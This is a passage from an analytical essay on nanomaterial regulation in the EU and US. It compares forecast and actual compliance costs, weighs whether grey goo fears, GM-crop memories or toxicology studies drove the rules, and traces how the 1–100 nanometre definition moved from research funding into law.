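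*A Study to support the Impact Assessment of relevant regulatory options* (2014), by the consultancy Matrix Insight, estimated the testing costs of the changes to REACH. Matrix Insight combined test prices collected from laboratories with an earlier study's assumptions about how many nanoforms companies would need to test. The baseline was €183 million, the cost of testing under the existing law as ECHA's guidance interpreted it. Clarifying what companies had to submit would add about €31 million, or €104 million with further tests. The most demanding option would add €270 million, while a lighter scheme, with fewer tests and more use of other evidence, would save €136 million.

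The total for the same materials could therefore range from about €47 million to €453 million. Matrix Insight warned that these figures would also depend on the number of nanoforms and on how often a company could reuse one form's test results for another.

### What firms and governments spent

The EPA's reporting rule offers the clearest comparison between a forecast and what happened. In 2017 the agency expected industry to spend $27.79 million in the first year and $3.09 million in each later year. In 2020 it still expected 285 firms to respond every year, at a total cost of about $3.07 million. It received only 27 reports in three years, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024) cut the estimate to $69,197 a year, around 2% of the previous figure.

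By May 2025 the EPA had received 90 notifications since the rule began, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*. The 2024 estimate works out at about $7,700 per report, so

90 × $7,700 ≈ $690,000

The original forecast implied nearly $50 million over the same eight years or so.

The lower figure probably leaves out most of the work, though, because it counts only firms that sent in a report. Danish officials estimated that Denmark's register cost businesses €2.9 million to €6.6 million. Companies that notified a product spent only €46,900 of that. Other companies spent the rest checking whether the law applied to them and deciding that it did not.

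If American firms had done as much fruitless checking for each report as Danish firms did, the total cost would be more than $40 million, close to what the EPA first expected. The actual cost is very likely lower, because the Danish law covered consumer goods, whose sellers may know nothing about particle sizes, while the American rule covers chemical firms that make small particles on purpose. It is still almost certainly higher than $690,000.

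France's register was cheap for the government, which spent about €250,000 to set it up, €30,000 a year to operate it and roughly €110,000 a year on staff. Companies spent more, and Camboni and colleagues collected a few detailed cases. A multinational that notified over 250 nanomaterials in 2013 spent around €28,000 on reading the law, gathering information, answering customers and similar tasks, and more than €260,000 on characterisation. At its stated price of €10,000 per material, €260,000 would pay for characterising only about a tenth of the materials it notified, which fits its admission that more than half of its notifications were incomplete. A small pigment maker with 25 nanomaterials spent two or three days understanding the law, ten days gathering data and about two weeks dealing with customers' questions. A distributor with ten materials simply cited its suppliers' notification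 numbers.

| Measure | Forecast cost | Known spending |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule, firms | $27.79 million in the first year, then $3.09 million a year | About $69,000 a year, counting only firms that report |
| Danish register, firms | – | €2.9–6.6 million, mostly by firms with nothing to report |
| French register, government | – | €250,000 to set up, then about €140,000 a year |
| EU register by substance | €60–145 million in the first year | None, because the EU did not build it |
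| EU register by use | €5.3 billion in the first year | None, because the EU did not build it |
| Testing under REACH | €47–453 million, depending on the option | Unknown |
| Testing every nanomaterial on the US market | $249 million to $1.18 billion | None under such a requirement, because no agency imposed one |

Whether these sums are large depends on the market they are compared with. The Commission valued world sales of nanomaterials at about €20 billion in 2012, with most of the volume in long-established commodities such as carbon black and silica. The higher estimate for a substance register, €145 million, is 0.7% of those sales. If Europe had a quarter of the market, the register would cost about 3% of European sales, and only in the first year. Even the most demanding REACH option would have cost a little over 2% of one year's world sales.

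The American testing figure of $1.18 billion is harder to compare with the size of the industry. Choi and Ramachandran cite Lux Research's forecast of more than $50 billion in nano-enabled products worldwide in 2006, and the testing figure is about 2% of that. But Lux counted finished goods. The materials that would need testing were worth far less, so the tests would have cost their makers much more than 2% of the materials' value.

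Averages also obscure the effect on firms that earned little from nanomaterials. Nearly half of the companies that answered the French survey earned less than €250,000 a year from nanomaterials and products containing them. A single €10,000 characterisation would cost one of these companies at least 4% of that revenue. The Commission expected characterisation costs to fall mainly on materials made in small volumes, and therefore more heavily on small and medium-sized firms. New materials often start in small volumes, so even a modest total cost could discourage the kind of work that governments had funded nanotechnology programmes to encourage.

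### Who complied

ECHA expected companies to update their REACH registrations for about 300 substances with nanoforms. By 1 January 2020, when the new duties began, it had received 95 submissions covering 36 substances, or about 12% of the expected number, according to National Law Review's *ECHA Urges Companies to Provide More Data on Nanoforms* (2020) and CosmeticOBS. ECHA reminded companies that unregistered nanomaterials within the law's scope were now on the market illegally.

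The figure of 300 was an estimate that ECHA compiled from the French and Belgian registers and a catalogue of cosmetic ingredients. According to the Nanotechnology Industries Association, ECHA raised it to 375 in June 2020 and later returned it to 300. The pigment makers' group Eurocolour argued that 30% of the pigments, dyes and fillers on the EU's list did not belong there. Even if 30% of all 300 substances were mistakes, companies would have registered only 36 of the remaining 210, or 17%. However, ECHA made its count on the first day, so the count does not distinguish companies that registered late from those that never registered.

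The quality of the registrations has also been a problem. German authorities reviewed the rules after five years and judged them "a good first step" that needed further changes, according to *Information requirements for substances in nanoform* (2025) from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. A summary from the environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium), *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025), adds that many registrations still lacked comprehensive data on what the nanoforms were and how they behaved. Companies were not entirely to blame, because there were too few standard test methods suited to nanomaterials.

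America's 90 reports are harder to interpret. The EPA had allowed for 360,000 hours of work in the first year, enough for up to 2,600 reports at its later estimate of 137 hours each. Some firms may have ignored the rule, or few materials may have met all its conditions, since it excludes particles that are small by accident and materials a firm had already notified the EPA about. In late 2025 the EPA moved to combine the paperwork approval for nanomaterials with one for asbestos reporting, an administrative change that leaves the reporting duty in place.

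France got a much better response, with 3,941 notifications from 933 organisations by July 2013. But only about 3% of the notifications came from manufacturers and more than half came from distributors, so many of them trace the same materials down the supply chain. The register also missed some of the materials that worried people most. Firms declared silver only in very small amounts for research. Camboni and colleagues suggest that nanosilver may have been entering France inside imported goods that do not normally release it, which importers did not have to declare.

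### Too much regulation or too little

Industry complains that governments imposed a broad and confusing set of duties on materials that people had used for decades. There is good evidence for part of this. About 80% of the substances on the French register had been on the market in some form before 1981. Companies told Camboni and colleagues that definitions differed between French law, EU cosmetics law and the Commission's own recommendation, and that foreign suppliers often did not understand what French customers were asking for. Departments within the same company might disagree about whether a substance was a nanomaterial. The firms in the survey ranked the French register as their second-heaviest regulatory burden, behind REACH as a whole and ahead of the EU's general law on classifying and labelling chemicals.

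Firms also said the register was hurting their business. Some customers had begun asking for "no nano" products to avoid the paperwork, and 24 of the 46 firms that answered the question reported a negative effect on research and development. But only 52 firms replied to the survey, two-thirds of them large, and firms annoyed by the register had more reason to reply. It was also the register's first full year, when costs are highest. The Commission looked for effects on research and found little beyond anecdotes.

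Kimbrell thought the problem was the opposite. He called the EPA's voluntary scheme "an unmitigated failure" and argued that TSCA gave firms a reason not to test their chemicals. The agency could restrict a chemical only by showing that it might pose an unreasonable risk, so a firm that ran no tests gave it no evidence to act on. He also criticised the FDA for assuming that its existing tests were "probably adequate" for nanoparticles. More than 70 organisations had by then signed a declaration calling for compulsory rules specific to nanomaterials. Christopher Bosso, a political scientist who studies American environmental regulation, has likewise argued that US agencies fitted nanomaterials into old laws and added little new.

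Kimbrell wrote in 2009, before the American reporting rule, the European registers and the REACH changes. His criticism still applies more to the United States than to Europe. The 2017 American rule does not require firms to test a nanoscale version of an existing chemical, and the EPA received one notification under it in the year to May 2025. European firms have had to supply safety data since 2020, though many have done so badly.

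Both sides have a case because a rule can burden many firms without regulating the risky materials very closely. Danish companies spent millions of euros finding out that they had nothing to declare, and French distributors filed thousands of notifications about familiar pigments and fillers, while officials still lacked basic data on many nanoforms.

For regulation, the second premise is true only in a weak form. Governments did react, and some small firms probably paid a good deal as a result. But measured spending is in the millions. The billion-euro estimates are for a register that the EU never built, and the billion-dollar estimate is for tests that the United States never ordered. The cost of REACH could most change this judgement. If companies eventually test all their nanoforms properly, it could reach hundreds of millions of euros, although most of them had not even registered at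 the start of 2020.

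## What moved the regulators: grey goo, GM crops or laboratory evidence

The third premise is that inflated claims caused the reaction. Promises of an industrial revolution might have persuaded officials that nanomaterials needed their own rules, or predictions of disaster might have frightened them into writing some. But officials also remembered the fight over genetically modified (GM) crops, had a growing number of animal studies, and worked under chemicals laws that already set out how to treat a new substance. They might have written much the same rules without the exaggeration.

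### Grey goo

Drexler's version of the danger, in *Engines of Creation*, begins with some arithmetic. Suppose a replicator needs 1,000 seconds to build a copy of itself, and every copy does the same. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough time for 36 doublings, so one replicator becomes

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

Drexler estimated that a replicator's copies would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two, unless they ran out of raw material first. He worried about replicators that could feed on living things and so would have plenty of material. Nobody had built such a replicator, so his claim about the risk depended entirely on his claim that one could be built, which Smalley later disputed.

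The idea reached a much wider audience in April 2000, when *Wired* published Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He called for "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop developing technologies that were too dangerous. The historian Patrick McCray, in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 1*, notes that the article drew international publicity just as Congress was preparing to vote on the NNI. The article doesn't seem to have harmed the programme much, since Congress funded it. Less than 1% of the $464 million for nanotechnology in 2001 went to the EPA.

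Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in late 2002, dramatized the fear of grey goo with a story about a greedy company working for the Pentagon that releases a swarm of self-replicating nanobots. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) listed Prince Charles among the public figures who had expressed concern about grey goo. In 2004 the prince wrote that he had never used the expression and did not believe tiny robots would devour the planet.

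By then Drexler was also backing away from the scenario. In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that molecular manufacturing would not need machines that could survive and copy themselves in the wild, so a runaway replicator was very unlikely to arise by accident, though somebody could still build one on purpose. He told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

### The call for a moratorium

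The ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM crops, began calling for a moratorium in 2002 and made its case at length in a January 2003 report, *The Big Down*. McCray groups this report with Joy's article and Crichton's novel. He writes that few if any American policymakers had talked about nanotechnology's environmental risks in 2000, but that by 2003 they could not ignore them. He attributes the change to popular culture, celebrity and activism, and says that none of these early warnings concerned a specific existing technology.

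He is right about Joy and Crichton but not quite fair to the ETC Group. The group wanted governments to halt commercial production of new nanomaterials, which were real products, because hardly anybody had studied what the particles did inside living things. That was a reasonable description of the evidence in 2003. Much of the group's rhetoric was inflated, but this claim, which mattered most for regulation, probably was not.

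In June 2003 Britain's science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. He explained in HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005) that he wanted a regulatory system that would "address public concerns" while letting the technology develop responsibly. Corporate Watch (2004), a campaign group, said he hoped to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare nanotechnology safe. On either account, public controversy was part of the reason for the study.

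The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* in July 2004. The academies saw no evidence that anybody could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and they rejected a moratorium. They were worried about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes, which they considered a small part of the field. They wanted factories and laboratories to treat these as hazardous until research showed otherwise, and regulators to treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, even if the ordinary form had been on sale for years.

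Publicity about several fears helped prompt an inquiry, which then dismissed the most famous of them. Corporate Watch thought the minister's plan had backfired.

### Rats, mice and asbestos

The academies' concern about small particles had a scientific history of its own. In the early 1990s, well before the NNI, researchers at the University of Rochester compared two sizes of titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, in the lungs of rats. Particles about 20 nanometres across caused more inflammation than the same mass of particles about 250 nanometres across. Surface area offers a likely explanation. For a fixed mass of round particles, total surface rises as the diameter falls, so the finer powder had about

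250 ÷ 20 = 12.5

times as much surface touching the lung. These researchers were interested in dust and air pollution, and had no trillion-dollar forecast to react to.

In 2004 two American groups published studies in which they placed carbon nanotubes directly in the lungs of rats and mice. Both found granulomas, small clumps of immune cells that form around material the body can't remove.

The best-known experiment, from May 2008, tested whether nanotubes, which are long, thin and durable like asbestos fibres, might do the same damage. National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos* describes how Craig Poland at the University of Edinburgh injected mice with four samples of nanotubes, two long and two short. Other mice received long or short asbestos fibres. The team also tested carbon black, which is made of the same element as nanotubes but does not form fibres, according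 to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Carbon Nanotubes That Look Like Asbestos, Behave Like Asbestos*.

Poland's team injected low doses of nanotubes or asbestos into the abdominal cavity, because its lining is the same kind of tissue as the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes the cancer mesothelioma. They then washed out the cavity and examined the fluid for immune cells and proteins. Long fibres of both materials caused strong inflammation and granulomas, while short fibres had little effect. An immune cell can swallow a short fibre and carry it away, but it cannot fully surround a long one, so it keeps releasing inflammatory chemicals.

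The experiment gave good evidence that shape and length matter. Because the researchers injected the nanotubes, it did not show how many long ones a factory worker would breathe in, or how many of those would travel from the lung to its lining. The team was looking for early warning signs of cancer, and the mice did not develop cancer itself. Unlike grey goo, though, the risk claim was modest and the researchers had tested it. The Royal Society had foreseen the result in 2004, as the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington group that pressed for more safety research, pointed out.

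### The revolt that officials expected

In the late 1990s, many European shoppers turned against GM food. Supermarkets took it off their shelves, and the EU approved no new GM crops, even for import, for about six years from 1998. Nanotechnology's supporters concluded that a promising technology could fail because the public disliked it, regardless of the safety data.

Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, told Congress in April 2003 that nanotechnology had a considerable "wow index", but that badly handled concerns could "turn wow into yuck and ultimately into bankrupt". Her example was GM food. *Settling into the midstream?* (Bosso, 2016), a review of nearly 90 scholarly papers on governing nanotechnology, found the same comparison repeatedly. Early writers mostly proposed to prevent a backlash by educating people. Congress took up the idea in the 2003 nanotechnology Act, which set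 aside money for research on public perceptions and for public discussion.

In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), the Dutch philosopher of science Arie Rip doubted the general law about public reactions that scientists and officials had drawn from the GM dispute and were using to guide their next steps. He called it a folk theory, meaning an expectation "based in some experience, but not necessarily systematically checked" (quoted in the blog post *Nanophobia-phobia?*, 2006).

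The physicist Richard Jones summarises Rip's objections in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*. According to the "wow-to-yuck" story, people accepted genetic engineering in the 1970s and turned on it later. Rip denies this, and the history supports him: Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some genetic engineering research at Harvard and MIT as early as 1976. Rip also thought that nanotechnologists imagined far more public fear than surveys found. He called this fear of the public's fear "nanophobia-phobia". Many insiders, for example, had expected a film of *Prey* to cause a major backlash.

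The surveys mostly found that people knew little about nanotechnology. For *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) questioned 1,862 American adults online in December 2006. In the group that represented general opinion, 81% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. After reading a neutral description of it, 53% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks and 36% thought the opposite.

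Braman and colleagues tested how learning more about nanotechnology affected people's views of its risks and benefits. About 1,500 participants read only the neutral description. About 350 others also read one paragraph on benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and another on risks, such as harm from inhaled particles. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits from 1 to 4, with higher numbers meaning more benefit.

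The average barely moved, at 2.66 without the extra information and 2.65 with it. But this hid movement in opposite directions. Among individualists, who tend to dislike restraints on markets and private choices, the average was 0.11 higher in the informed group. Among communitarians, who are more suspicious of business, it was 0.16 lower. The two groups therefore moved apart by

0.11 + 0.16 = 0.27

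points, about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. That is not a large effect, and the split between people with hierarchical and egalitarian values was weaker still.

The experiment also undermined the plan to win people over with facts. Earlier surveys had found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more, and in this sample 81% of the people familiar with it expected more benefit than risk. But these people were also less worried than others about guns, mad cow disease and nuclear power. Learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have reduced their worry about mad cow disease, so some shared outlook probably explained both their interest and their optimism. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, reported no support for the idea that becoming familiar with nanotechnology makes people approve of it.

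A short questionnaire can't predict a political movement. Braman and colleagues thought that nanotechnology might yet become as divisive as nuclear power, but it did not. Nerlich (2018), in *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, writes that the outcry academics anticipated never came, "despite of (or because of)" all the work on public engagement. If officials act to prevent a revolt and none follows, they may have prevented it, or it may never have been going to happen.

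An episode from 2010 suggests that the threat was small, at least in the United States. "The Nanotech Gamble", an investigative series by AOL News, claimed that nanoparticles can cause disease and death and that the government was doing little about it. The series came without a public meeting to reassure readers, yet Bosso reports that the public hardly noticed it. The office that runs the NNI, however, quickly published a rebuttal.

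France is the best counterexample. French protesters campaigned against nanotechnology for years and disrupted a series of national public meetings in 2009 and 2010, and France later opened the first compulsory national register. But the French parliament had approved the principle of compulsory declaration in August 2009, before the meetings began, so the disruptions cannot have influenced that decision, although earlier protests may have.

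People can also distrust a technology without believing the science-fiction scenarios about it. The NISE Network's *Public Perception*, written for American science educators, called the scenarios of Drexler, Joy and Crichton "simply a sideshow". It argued that in earlier disputes people had really worried about who would own and control the technology, and whether governments would put the public's long-term interests ahead of commercial ones. Dietram Scheufele and colleagues surveyed experts and the public and found that the experts were more concerned about nanotechnology's effects on health and the environment, as Big Think reported. An official who listened only to experts might therefore have been more cautious than one who followed the polls.

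### What the rules were about

If grey goo had moved regulators, we would expect them to have written rules about self-replication. Reynolds outlined possible rules in 2003. Governments could ban molecular manufacturing, confine it to the military, or allow civilian research under modest rules, the option he preferred. These modest rules would borrow from early biotechnology regulation and might include export controls, limits on access and inherently safe designs. The Foresight Institute had already drafted voluntary guidelines telling engineers not to build replicators that could survive in the natural environment.

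The fear of grey goo did not create any duty for makers of nanomaterials. Officials on both sides of the Atlantic instead ask them about particles, exposure and safety data. American law came closest to addressing grey goo in the 2003 Act, in which Congress asked the National Research Council to consider whether "self-replicating nanoscale machines" needed standards or guidelines. The government paid for this as part of a study, at no cost to manufacturers.

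The timing of the rules also doesn't fit very well with grey goo as their cause. Publicity about grey goo peaked between 2000 and 2003. Berkeley's reporting rule, one of the earliest anywhere, came in December 2006, after Drexler had disowned the accidental version of the scenario. Most of the European requirements came years later.

Toxicology is a better explanation, most clearly for American measures on carbon nanotubes. The EPA restricted how firms could use particular nanotubes, and in 2013 the government's occupational health institute recommended a limit on nanotubes and nanofibres in workplace air. Carbon nanotubes had harmed animals in several experiments, and the measures limit the kind of exposure that would matter if those results apply to people.

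Even here, a rule that followed a study was not always a response to it. The EPA published its notice on carbon nanotubes in October 2008, five months after the Edinburgh result, but the notice was about whether a nanotube counts as a new chemical. That depends on molecular structure, so the results in mice had no bearing on the answer.

The broader rules fit the laboratory evidence less well. The Edinburgh result supported a rule about long, thin, durable fibres, but most nano-specific rules start with particles of 1 to 100 nanometres. That category can include short nanotubes, which did little to the mice, as well as pigments and fillers that are not fibres. The titanium dioxide experiments give some support for regulating by size, but they suggest that risk rises gradually with surface area, with no sudden change at 100 nanometres. Toxicologists gave regulators a reason to look at small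 particles, but the 100-nanometre boundary had more to do with how governments had defined nanotechnology when they were funding it.

### The same promises on both sides of the Atlantic

American and European officials heard nearly the same promises and could read the same experiments, yet Europe wrote much stricter rules. A cause equally present in both places can't explain that difference, though officials in both may have needed it to act at all.

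In *Explaining Transatlantic Policy Divergence*, Justo-Hanani and Dayan (2015) compared policy documents, rulemaking and the positions of industry and campaigners to try to explain why EU and US regulation diverged. They concluded that differences in public attitudes, economic interests and lobbying were not enough to explain it. The EU had acted "in the absence of a policy crisis" and despite a substantial cost to industry.

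The evidence on lobbying counts against the idea that campaigners frightened European officials into acting. The Commission rejected calls from Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth for a moratorium on selling nano-products. Environmental groups also asked the EU to treat every nanomaterial as distinct from its ordinary form under REACH and to register nanomaterials at lower tonnages, but they lost on both points. Justo-Hanani and Dayan found that the ETC Group's campaigns had little effect on policy. The American group Environmental Defense had taken a different approach, working with the chemical company DuPont on voluntary oversight.

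They do leave room for indirect influence, citing the researcher Noela Invernizzi, who suggests that unions and campaigners calling for a moratorium pushed some governments, including Britain's, to commission risk studies. European trade unions also campaigned for a precautionary approach. Campaigners may therefore have helped start the process that led to the rules, even though they lost the argument for a moratorium.

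Justo-Hanani and Dayan prefer an explanation based on politics inside each system. They point to the EU's institutions, its greater willingness to act before the evidence is complete, and its ambition to lead the world in regulation. A related article, *European risk governance of nanotechnology* (2015), dates the EU's effort to tighten control from 2004. The European Parliament did much to speed this up in 2009. That April it passed a resolution, drafted by a Swedish Green, rejecting the Commission's view that existing laws covered the risks. Justo-Hanani's later book, *Governing Nanotechnology Safety*, treats green politicians as drivers of the European policy.

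Rodine-Hardy (2016) similarly concluded in *Nanotechnology and Global Environmental Politics* that politics explains the difference better than technology does. The gap has lasted, and Justo-Hanani (2025), in *The Sources of EU’s International Influence on Nanotechnology Risk Regulation and Governance*, still describes the EU as a world leader in regulating these risks.

This explanation is persuasive on the whole, but with only two cases, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from institutions, precaution or ambition, because the EU had more of all three. The absence of a crisis also does not rule out fear of one. Bosso notes that memories of GM food still haunted European discussions of nanotechnology, and a Commission official who remembered 1998 might support labels to prevent a crisis.

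### Did the old laws decide it?

Bosso gives hype even less weight in explaining the American outcome. In his view, officials fitted nanomaterials into decades-old chemicals laws, and those laws survived because industry and campaigners could not agree on how to change them. He thought fundamental reform was unlikely unless people came to believe there was a crisis. The government responded to safety worries largely by paying for research. Annual spending on research into nanotechnology's health and environmental risks rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, though this was still only about 5% of the federal nanotechnology budget.

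The treatment of carbon nanotubes supports him. Once the EPA decided that nanotubes could count as new chemicals, it reviewed them under the procedure it also used for obscure solvents and dyes, so hype was not necessary for these reviews.

The rest is harder to explain by existing law. TSCA did not require the EPA to write a special reporting rule for nanoscale forms of existing chemicals in 2017. In Europe, REACH already covered nanomaterials, and legislators added specific duties anyway. Existing law can explain why officials chose one legal tool over another, but not why anyone decided that "nano" was a category worth regulating.

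This is where the promoters' claims most plausibly made a difference. Most of the substances on the French register had been on sale for decades before anyone asked firms to declare them as nanomaterials. The old pigments had not changed, but governments and companies had spent years presenting very different small things as one revolutionary technology, and critics and regulators then adopted the category. Klaessig gives a more specific version of this account, in which the EPA inherited the NNI's "unique phenomena". Without the promotion, the EPA would probably still have reviewed carbon nanotubes and toxicologists would still have worried about fine dust, but it is hard to imagine a national register that grouped both with paint pigment.

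That is a guess about what would otherwise have happened, and the evidence cannot settle it. The mid-century boom in synthetic chemicals led to broad chemicals laws, so a quiet expansion in nanomaterials might eventually have led to similar laws. Nobody can say how long Britain would have waited to hold its 2004 inquiry if Joy and Crichton had written about something else.

The third premise therefore fails for grey goo, which drew a lot of attention to nanotechnology but had almost no effect on the rules. It also fails for the carbon nanotube reviews, because the EPA had a legal duty to carry them out and soon had evidence of illness in mice. Officials' fear of another GM revolt did influence policy, but it came from the history of a different technology and mostly led to surveys, public meetings and education programmes. The premise is most likely to be true of the size-based registers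 and reporting rules, where promoters had helped to create the category that regulators then used. Even there, the promoters' claims were one of several causes, and Congress and the European Parliament acted very differently after hearing them.

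## How a definition written for funding became a test in law

The NNI defines its field as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications". The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) still contains these words.

This definition works well for handing out research money. Its vague upper limit matters little because scientists read each proposal, and novelty is more or less what a funding agency wants to support. A regulator, however, needs a test that a company can apply to a powder to get a yes or no answer. Whether the reaction to nanotechnology was misdirected, as the fourth premise claims, depends a good deal on how regulators turned the NNI's definition into such a test.

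### How a promise raised the demand for evidence

The mechanism Klaessig describes starts with the EPA's practice of judging a new chemical partly by similar ones already on sale, which helps the agency meet its 90-day deadline.

This works only if the new chemical is like the old ones. The 2003 nanotechnology Act referred to "fundamentally new molecular organization, properties, and functions". Suppose a firm notifies the EPA of a carbon nanotube. The obvious comparison is graphite, which is also pure carbon, but if the nanotube's properties are fundamentally new, data on graphite can't fill the gaps in data on the nanotube. Standard tests may not help either, because an unknown phenomenon might itself be a toxic effect. If the older chemical also contains nanoscale particles, its past tests are in doubt too. The agency then has to ask the firm for more evidence, so a claim that helped scientists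 win research funding adds to what a manufacturer must later prove.

The EPA asked nanotube makers for more information, firm by firm, before recognising nanotubes as a class. A firm could get an exemption by showing that its process exposed neither workers nor the environment to nanotubes. In Klaessig's view, the agency was considering exposure to make up for an incomplete definition, which seems sensible.

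Klaessig is almost the only witness for this account, and he is not neutral, since his employer at the time, Degussa, made fine silica and carbon black. His best evidence is from a meeting of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where EPA staff asked why ISO's definition of a nanomaterial included "approximately" and did not mention "unique" phenomena. Their questions suggest that the agency took the NNI's language seriously.

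Even if Klaessig is right about the mechanism, the extra demands for evidence were not necessarily misdirected. The claim that nanotubes were novel was roughly correct, though not in the way its promoters had hoped. Long nanotubes behaved like asbestos in mice, and a reviewer who judged them by graphite would have missed this. The demands would be misdirected only if regulators also treated materials with nothing new about them as novel. The EPA largely avoided this when it decided that size alone was not grounds to reopen the listings of carbon black or silver.

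### Rewriting the definition

The bodies that took up the NNI's definition each changed it to suit their own work. ISO and another standards organisation, ASTM International, dropped novelty from the definition. Their committees included industry scientists who wanted to sell new materials but also to protect old ones. Some represented firms that had sold "ultrafine" powders since nanometres were called millimicrons. A definition that referred to unspecified "unique phenomena" might have cast doubt on tests those powders had already passed. The committees settled on a definition covering objects of approximately 1 to 100 nanometres.

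The FDA's 2014 guidance covers products engineered at about 1 to 100 nanometres, and raises the upper limit to 1,000 nanometres for products whose size gives them their properties. The higher limit makes sense for medicines, because particles that carry drugs are often larger than 100 nanometres. The agency's later draft guidance on drugs leaves out proteins, viruses and nucleic acids, which are very small but not new.

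The EPA kept novelty as a requirement in its 2017 reporting rule. The European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022), which compares definitions from around the world, quotes the rule as covering only materials that exhibit "one or more unique and novel properties". The agency had dropped "approximately" and kept "unique", which fits the questions its staff had asked at ISO. According to Klaessig, the idea of uniqueness led the EPA to demand more of firms, but in this rule it reduces those demands by excluding particles that are small by accident.

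The European Commission kept the size range and deliberately dropped the novelty requirement. The European Parliament had asked for a science-based definition in 2009, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, advised using size as the only defining property (JRC 2010). The Commission wanted a test with a yes-or-no answer, and it thought a "novel property" criterion would be hard to enforce and would change over time. It also wanted to avoid any assumption about hazard.

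This left Europe with the NNI's figure of 100 nanometres but not the reason for it. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* acknowledged that people commonly used this figure but that "there is no scientific evidence to support the appropriateness of this value". The Commission's 2022 review was more positive, finding that the vast majority of distinctively nanoscale effects occur below 100 nanometres. But it added that some materials change abruptly in this range, while others change gradually and less.

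| Body | Size | Other conditions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNI | About 1–100 nm | Unique phenomena enable novel applications | Directing research money |
| ISO | About 1–100 nm | None | Shared vocabulary |
| FDA, 2014 | About 1–100 nm, or up to 1,000 nm | Engineered; above 100 nm, the size must give the product its properties | Advice to firms |
| EPA, 2017 | 1–100 nm | Unique and novel properties; at least 1% of the weight | Reporting |
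| European Commission, 2011 and 2022 | 1–100 nm | At least half of the particles by number | Use across EU laws |

### Half of the particles

Under the Commission's 2011 definition, a material is a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one direction. Long, thin fibres and thin flakes therefore count. Particles in a clump are counted separately, because they may keep their nanoscale properties inside it or break free later. The particles can be natural, accidental or manufactured.

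The Commission chose to count particles rather than weigh them because a few large particles can outweigh many small ones. One particle a millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion particles of the same substance that are 100 nanometres across. If the test used mass, a little coarse powder could exempt a material from the rules.

Suppose that a powder has 1% of its mass in round particles 50 nanometres across and 99% in round particles 300 nanometres across. Mass rises with the cube of the diameter, so each large particle weighs as much as

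(300 ÷ 50)³ = 216

small ones. For every 99 large particles there are therefore 216 small ones, and the small particles' share of the total is

216 ÷ (216 + 99) ≈ 69%

A powder can count as a nanomaterial even when 99% of its weight is in particles well above the size limit, while a powder made entirely of particles 120 nanometres across does not count, no matter how toxic it is.

The comparison looks worse for the definition when made by surface area, which may explain why fine titanium dioxide inflamed rats' lungs more than coarse titanium dioxide did. A sphere's surface area divided by its volume is 6 divided by its diameter, so each cubic centimetre of solid has about 21 square metres of surface in the first powder and 50 in the second. If surface area causes the damage, the second powder is the greater concern, yet the definition excludes it.

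Definitions based on weight and on number can also classify the same powder differently. If the small particles made up only 0.5% of the first powder's mass, they would still be about 52% of its particles. The powder would remain a nanomaterial in Europe but fall outside the American reporting rule, which excludes anything with less than 1% small particles by weight.

The 50% threshold did not come from toxicology either. The Commission's scientific advisers had suggested a statistical test with a threshold of 0.15%, which would have covered a very wide range of ordinary powders. For example, a powder whose particle sizes follow a bell curve with a mean of 240 nanometres and a standard deviation of 50 would qualify, because about 0.26% of its particles are smaller than 100 nanometres. The Commission thought this too broad and chose 50%, partly because people usually name a material after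 its main component. A Swiss guideline uses 1% by number, an Australian definition uses 10%, and Europe's trade unions suggested 80%, with a separate category for materials between 10% and 80%. This range supports the argument of David Dana, a law professor at Northwestern University, that science should inform the choice of threshold but cannot determine it.

In 2022 the Commission refined the definition to cover only solid particles, which rules out droplets and bubbles, and to exclude single molecules. It also replaced a list of carbon materials with general rules for very thin rods and plates. Under the old list, the smallest fullerenes (football-shaped carbon molecules), those under a nanometre across, counted as nanomaterials by special exception, but on a strict reading larger ones did not, because they were molecules and not particles.

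The most disputed change was to fix the threshold at 50%. The 2011 version had let lawmakers lower it to as little as 1% where they had concerns about health, the environment or competitiveness. Environmental and other campaign groups objected to losing this option, although no EU law had used it. The Commission replied that regulators could still act on a material with fewer small particles, but shouldn't call it a nanomaterial. The new wording does not automatically change existing laws, and according to JRC (2025), REACH still used the 2011 version in June 2025.

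### Is size good enough as a first test?

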